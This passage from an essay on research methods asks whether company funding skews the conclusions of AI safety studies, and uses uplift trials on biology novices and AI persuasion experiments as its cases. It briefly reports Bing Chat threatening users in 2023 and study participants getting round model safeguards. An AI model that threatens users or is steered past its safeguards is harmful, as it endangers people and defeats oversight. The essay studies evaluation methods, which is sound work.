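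The prospects are much better at *r* = 0.05, but nobody knows the real value for AI companies, and whether the design is feasible depends on it. My guess is that it is nearer the higher figure, because colleagues at one company often study the same few models and go through the same approval process.

The formula treats the companies as a sample from a larger population, but a handful of companies build nearly all the most advanced models. If a paper covers all of them, there is no larger population to generalize to, and the ordinary sample sizes are enough to test whether these companies' papers are more favorable than others. They are not enough to show that sponsorship makes papers more favorable, because with three or five companies, one company's unusually good model or unusually frank safety team can produce the gap.

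Unsponsored papers are less of a problem, because public money for AI research as a whole comes from many sources. The three most frequent funders in Gnewuch and Ruas's data, an EU program and the British and German research agencies, account for 3%, 1.8% and 1.8% of the funders named. Safety papers without company or foundation money could therefore form a fairly diverse comparison group if they name their funders.

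### People who change funders

Sorting papers by sponsor assumes that each paper belongs in one group, but AI safety researchers often change funders. For example, a doctoral student on a Coefficient Giving grant might run experiments with free credits from one company, then take a job at another before the paper appears. A reviewer could group the paper with foundation-funded work based on its acknowledgments, with the second company based on the author's affiliation, or with the first company under a rule that counts free materials.

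AI researchers often move to industry. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that a quarter of those at five leading institutions do so. Someone who hopes to be hired by a company may avoid criticizing it, and funding statements don't cover jobs that researchers don't have yet.

Company and outside researchers also often write papers together. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, only 1,574 of the 16,226 papers with a company author, about one in ten, had no authors from elsewhere. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers at the three conferences but led only 42 of them. Training programs also mix the groups. MATS, which led the most papers (48), pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at AI companies.

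A fixed cutoff for past ties would make the coding more consistent, but any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues followed the journals' own rules, which cover three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. Under those rules, an industry grant that an author received four and a half years ago would count as a tie for a paper in *Science* but not for one in *Nature*.

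Company support was also concentrated in the social media sample, where the top 10% of authors received 79% of it, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Only 21% of authors had a company tie, but half of the articles had at least one such author. If AI safety is similar, a few well-connected researchers will appear in many of the sponsored papers, and those papers will be alike for reasons unrelated to which company paid. The same researchers may also appear in some unsponsored papers, which would make the two groups less independent.

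### Attempts so far

Apparently nobody has yet published a comparison of the conclusions of AI safety or AI ethics papers by funder. Researchers have mostly counted ties or compared something other than conclusions.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), an early example, compared the role of large technology companies in AI research with that of the tobacco industry in health research. It found that 10 of 17 position papers on the ethics and social impact of AI had at least one author with past financial ties to a large technology company. It didn't sort the papers by what they argued, and in any case 17 would have been too few to compare conclusions by funding. Of 267 computer science professors who work on AI, 125 had such ties, 23 didn't, and the status of the other 119 was unknown.

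Later studies used much larger samples but compared other outcomes. Gnewuch and Ruas compared citations, and Strauss and colleagues compared citations and topics. Citations show whose research gets attention. A difference in topics may well be an effect of sponsorship, but it doesn't show whether two papers on the same question reach different conclusions.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues probably came closest, in a neighboring field. They grouped the 295 social media articles by the literature each article cites and found five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern fits the worry that companies steer attention from their products to their users. The researchers say they can't prove this, and they didn't code the articles' conclusions.

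A pooled review of AI safety is therefore impossible for now. A few quick comparison papers wouldn't make one possible, because detecting a ratio of 1.27 takes around nine to eleven of them.

Some of the data for a first comparison paper already exist. The LessWrong researchers published their list of safety papers and the code that produced it. Bosten and Kleinberg released the full texts of their NLP papers and suggested checking whether papers with industry authors present their findings differently. Researchers could build on these data by recording both affiliations and acknowledgments, treating foundation and mixed funding as separate categories, and looking for undisclosed ties in at least a random subset of papers.

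The most useful thing such a paper could publish is a table of the number of favorable and unfavorable papers for each funder. The variation between funders would give a first rough estimate of *r*, and so a better idea of how many companies any later study would need.

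## Whether AI safety papers ask comparable questions

A table of favorable and unfavorable papers for each funder would mean little if one company's papers measured something different from everyone else's. In medicine, two studies are comparable if they match on question, population, comparator, outcome measure and date. Most AI safety papers fail to match on at least one of these, and many have no comparator.

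### Papers that don't fit the design

Many papers propose a method, such as a new way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers usually compare their method with older ones and conclude that theirs works better, whoever funded the work. If 95% of unsponsored method papers reach such a favorable conclusion, the risk ratio for sponsored versus unsponsored papers can't exceed 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05, so there would be almost no increase from sponsorship to detect.

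Other papers show that something is possible, for example that a certain phrasing makes a chatbot answer questions it normally refuses. One success proves the point, so there is no rate to compare, and researchers rarely write a paper about an attack that failed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It describes red teaming as useful for showing that a dangerous capability exists, but not for deciding whether a model systematically helps people without expertise. Position papers, which argue for a policy or a research agenda, often have no result to compare with the conclusion.

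Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, come closer to a drug trial because every model answers the same questions, sometimes alongside human experts. But a score by itself isn't a conclusion about safety. The experiments most like a drug trial give a model to one group of people and something else to another.

Even these experiments are hard to compare if they were run at different times. A drug keeps its formula for decades, so trials from 1995 and 2010 can belong in one meta-analysis. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, in which participants gained access to ChatGPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. A co-author wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models launched while the trial ran. The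 treatment changed during the study, and it will change much more between studies.

### Experiments on novices and biology

Uplift experiments measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Much of this work is about whether novices could make biological weapons, so participants write plans or practice on harmless materials.

Hong and colleagues' trial is the largest in a physical laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on tasks that need only a computer. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, ran that study with the nonprofit SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and UC Berkeley. Gupta and colleagues, mostly from Amazon, tested one of the company's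 unreleased models with an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. The AI developer Reflection included a trial of its own model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Study | Funder or operator | Design | Outcome measure | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | US government laboratory | 10 employees; internet with or without a model | Steps completed in a bacterial experiment | No significant difference, slight lean toward the model |
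| Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | 153 people; internet with or without models | Three laboratory tasks completed | No substantial increase, modest benefit |
| Zhang | Scale Labs and partners | Internet with or without models; eight sets of tasks | Accuracy of answers | Substantial uplift |
| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon | 527 people, 139 of them in biology; internet or a model | Experts' grades for written plans | No material uplift in biology |
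| Reflection | Reflection | Small trial; Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3 | Rubric with 14 indicators | Beam gives less help than Kimi K3 |

"Novice" means something different in each row. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant field but no finished degree. Scale Labs recruited some people with science backgrounds who could program in Python and others from the humanities, and a few in both groups had experience testing language models. These differences probably matter. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions.

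The studies also differed in their models' safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Zhang's participants had to work around the safeguards, although 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

The outcome measures differ most. People with models were 0.79 times as likely as the internet-only group to complete Hong's three laboratory tasks (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). In Zhang's study, they were 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks (2.63 to 6.87). A fixed-effect pool would give a ratio of about 3.3, with Zhang's study getting six times the weight of Hong's, but that ratio would not estimate the effect on either kind of task. The gap between the two results is also larger than chance would easily produce (P = .01). If a reviewer coded Scale Labs as a company and Hong's trial as independent,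 company research would look more alarming, but the difference between the tasks is the more likely explanation.

Reflection's trial addresses a different question because it compares Beam with Kimi K3. Beam can give a novice a lot of help and still look good if Kimi K3 gives more. This may be the right comparison for a release decision, since it measures what Beam adds to the models people can already get. It doesn't show whether Beam is more useful than a search engine.

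Gupta and colleagues' decision rule also makes "no uplift" a likely finding. They count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests and amounts to at least 10% of the scale. It must also hold both for people who plan with the model from the start and for those who use it to revise an earlier plan. The rule is defensible, and they fixed it in advance. But a university team that required only a significant difference could report uplift from the same data.

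Reviewers can't rely on other papers for the basic facts of a study's design. Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2024 evaluation of GPT-4 as lacking a control group, but it had one, whose participants had only internet access.

These five studies can't be combined in one meta-analysis. The two laboratory trials match best, with a total of 163 participants, and no company ran either one. More trials will come slowly, since Hong's cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR post proposes running such trials every six months and suggests that AI companies could fund them jointly. At that rate, collecting the 178 studies needed to detect a risk ratio of 1.34 would take 89 years. If the companies paid for all of them, the trials might be similar enough to combine, but there would be no unsponsored group to compare them with.

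### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion experiments are easier to compare because most of them measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), is the most extensive. It was done with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. In the fourth, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to a charity.

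The stated conclusion is that frontier AI systems out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. The size of the advantage depends on which humans they faced:

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
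| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

This is the AI version of choosing a weak comparator. Without distorting any data, a company could advertise its model's persuasiveness by testing it against random online workers and reporting twice the advantage it would have over coached debaters, or play down the danger by limiting the model to short, slow messages and reporting no advantage.

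The result also depends on when researchers measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the opinion experiments. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This isn't in the abstract, so a coder who reads only abstracts would miss the paper's most reassuring finding.

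The fourth experiment shows why a pilot should record differences as well as ratios. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective. But the canvassers' interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 even if the AI's figure were exact. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated much more precisely, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

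Hackenburg and colleagues cite two earlier studies (Salvi and colleagues, 2025; Schoenegger and colleagues, 2026) which suggest that chatbots can match or beat online workers at persuasion. Reviewers could probably pool effect sizes from such studies to estimate how persuasive AI is, if they kept each type of human opponent separate. But they couldn't compare results by sponsor, because none of the three studies seems to be a developer's test of its own model. The independent studies are also less diverse than they look, because Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues have written at least two other papers on AI persuasion.

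### The same model under two evaluators

The tightest design would hold the model fixed. Its developer and an outside body would each test it on the same task, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. Developers publish such tests, and outside bodies do too, but the available ones don't form pairs:

| Model | Evaluator | Design | Outcome measure | Stated conclusion |
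|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, before launch | Reflection, its developer | Small human trial against Kimi K3 | Rubric for written plans | Less help than Kimi K3 |
| An unreleased Amazon model | Amazon, its developer | 527 people, compared with internet access | Experts' grades for written plans | Material uplift only in planning radiological attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute and universities | 2,888 people, compared with 18 canvassers | Share of £1 donated | AI raises more money |

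Each of these would need a counterpart with the same task and scoring. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't provide one either, because its participants could switch between three developers' models, so it did not evaluate any single model separately.

Timing would make results hard to compare even if developers and outside testers cooperated. After finding uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon's team trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filter. They report that the model then passed the same tests. An outside body testing the released model would see only the repaired version, so it could reach a more reassuring conclusion than the developer did from its first test, without either being wrong.

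Missing reports are also a concern. Casper and colleagues note that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Reviewers in medicine can sometimes get unpublished trials from regulators, but reviewers of AI safety research would have to ask the developer for most unpublished evaluations.

The group of matched pairs is still the most worth building. It needs fewer studies than the others because matching removes most of the differences between models and dates. A developer could start by giving an outside team its rubric, its instructions to participants and the exact version of the model.

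### A trial that two coders would read differently

Hong and colleagues' trial would be the hardest to enter in any table of conclusions. Its three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%).

One coder could reasonably call the trial reassuring. The authors had preregistered this as their main comparison, and the result was slightly unfavorable to the models. They conclude that models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". In the METR post, the co-author writes that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates and suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

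Another coder could just as reasonably call it alarming. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. For growing cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, with a one-sided P value of .025 (about .05 two-sided). A statistical analysis combining all five tasks estimated that language models raise success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. The abstract uses both "did not substantially increase" and "a modest performance benefit" in the same sentence.

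The code depends on which rule the coders apply:

| Rule | Code for this trial |
|---|---|
| Did models significantly improve the main endpoint? | Reassuring |
| Is the best estimate for a typical task above 1? | Alarming |
| Do the authors say that models help novices at all? | Alarming |
| Do the authors say that models help substantially? | Reassuring |
| Can the data exclude a doubling of success? | Neither |

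Other researchers' conclusions already differ in this way. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, interprets the trial as suggesting that AI "could provide some degree of uplift". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that controlled studies found limited evidence that AI adds substantially to what the internet already offers. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports both no significant advantage on the main measure and "a positive trend" across the steps.

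The last rule in the table fits the data best. So few people finished the tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If one more person with a model had finished and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The 1.4-fold estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval also includes harm and a large benefit. A coder should enter "inconclusive" for the result and "mixed" for the conclusion, even though many comparison papers have no such categories.

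The funder is almost as hard to code. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, Sentinel Bio funds work on biological threats, and the Packard Foundation is a general charity. The first two each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which commented on the design and authorized publication. The paper says funders had no authority over the design, and the authors declare no competing interests. They thank employees of six AI companies for help with the design and operations. One of them, Satyapriya Krishna of Amazon, is also an author of Gupta and colleagues' paper, so even two trials with different funders aren't fully independent.

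### What each funder would like to hear

In medicine, a company usually wants its drug to work, but an AI funder may gain from either reassurance or alarm. A developer gains from reassurance about its own model, because a finding of danger can delay a release or invite regulation. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which stressed scientific doubt to delay regulation. The same developer can gain from alarm if the danger lies in a rival's model, or if the finding makes its own product look powerful. A foundation that pays for work on catastrophic risks has more reason to welcome alarm, as do research groups that depend on its grants. Before anyone codes a paper, reviewers therefore have to write down which conclusion counts as favorable for each funder, and whether that changes when the study covers someone else's model. Hong's trial has no single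 favorable conclusion, because an industry body and a biosecurity funder both paid for it, so it belongs in a separate category for mixed funding.

### A pilot with one question

A first comparison paper should ask something narrow, such as whether novices with a language model do better on a biological task than novices with internet access only. Of the five uplift studies above, four qualify, since Reflection's has no internet-only group. RAND and OpenAI each ran an experiment of this kind in 2024, which makes six. A pilot with about twenty studies would need new trials, or the ones that developers describe only in the reports they publish with new models. The protocol could look like this:

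1. Before searching, the team registers its search terms, its rules for neutral conclusions and mixed funding, and a list of which conclusion favors which funder.
2. One person records each study's funders, its authors' employers and any free access to models.
3. Two others grade the conclusions without knowing the funder, from copies that also hide the models' names. The team reports their kappa.
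4. Next to each conclusion, the team records the effect on the study's main endpoint, with its confidence interval. Laboratory and computer tasks stay in separate groups.
5. The team publishes the counts for each funder and recalculates the confidence interval for several assumed degrees of similarity between one funder's studies.

The fourth step solves much of the problem with Hong's trial. The table would list the trial's result as 0.79 with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and nobody would have to decide whether that is reassuring. Coding the conclusion would still require judgment, but readers could see how much data supported it.

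In an invented set of twenty studies, 6 of the 8 company-funded studies (75%) are reassuring, compared with 6 of the 12 others (50%), so the risk ratio is 1.5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/6 − 1/12) = 0.354, and 1.96 times that is 0.693, the logarithm of 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from half the ratio to twice the ratio, or 0.75 to 3.0. The odds ratio is 3.0, with an interval of 0.4 to 21.

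Suppose that Hong's trial is one of the six reassuring studies in the second group. The ratio then depends on how the team codes it:

| Treatment of Hong's trial | Company-funded | Others | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other funding, reassuring | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 1.50 |
| Other funding, not reassuring | 6 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 1.80 |
| Company funding, reassuring | 7 of 9 | 5 of 11 | 1.71 |
| Company funding, not reassuring | 6 of 9 | 5 of 11 | 1.47 |
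| Left out as mixed | 6 of 8 | 5 of 11 | 1.65 |

The ratio is about 1.5 or 1.8 depending on how one contested study is coded. That is a large change for a single study, but it is small next to an interval of 0.75 to 3.0, so at this sample size chance is a bigger problem than coding.

Clustering by funder widens the interval further. Suppose one company paid for five of the eight company-funded studies and three other companies paid for one each, while three other funders each paid for four of the remaining twelve. If the correlation between studies from the same funder is 0.2, the interval becomes 0.63 to 3.6. Twenty studies are too few to give a useful estimate of that correlation, so the team would have to report the interval for several assumed correlations.

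### Whether to publish a ratio of 1.5

Even an inconclusive pilot would provide numbers that nobody has now. If about half of independent studies are reassuring, detecting a risk ratio of 1.5 takes 55 studies in each group, so a later team could aim for that. The kappa would measure how consistently people can code these conclusions. Later reviewers could add the pilot's counts to their own, and its records would show how many developers declined to share their unpublished trials. The registered list of which conclusions favor which funder might be the most valuable part, because agreeing on one after a controversial result is much harder.

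On the other hand, people would quote the number without its interval. "Company-funded AI studies are 50% more likely to be reassuring" would be true of the twenty studies but sound like a finding about the industry. If funding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Companies could also misuse the pilot by citing its P value of .37 as evidence that their money has no influence.

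The more serious objection is that more studies might not fix the ratio. If developers mostly grade written plans against strict thresholds and universities mostly test people on computer tasks, the ratio would measure that difference in design.

These objections count more against the pooled ratio than against the pilot. The team could publish the full table of studies and effect sizes, and the abstract could give the raw counts, 6 of 8 and 6 of 12, instead of the ratio. Those counts are hard to quote without revealing how few studies there are.
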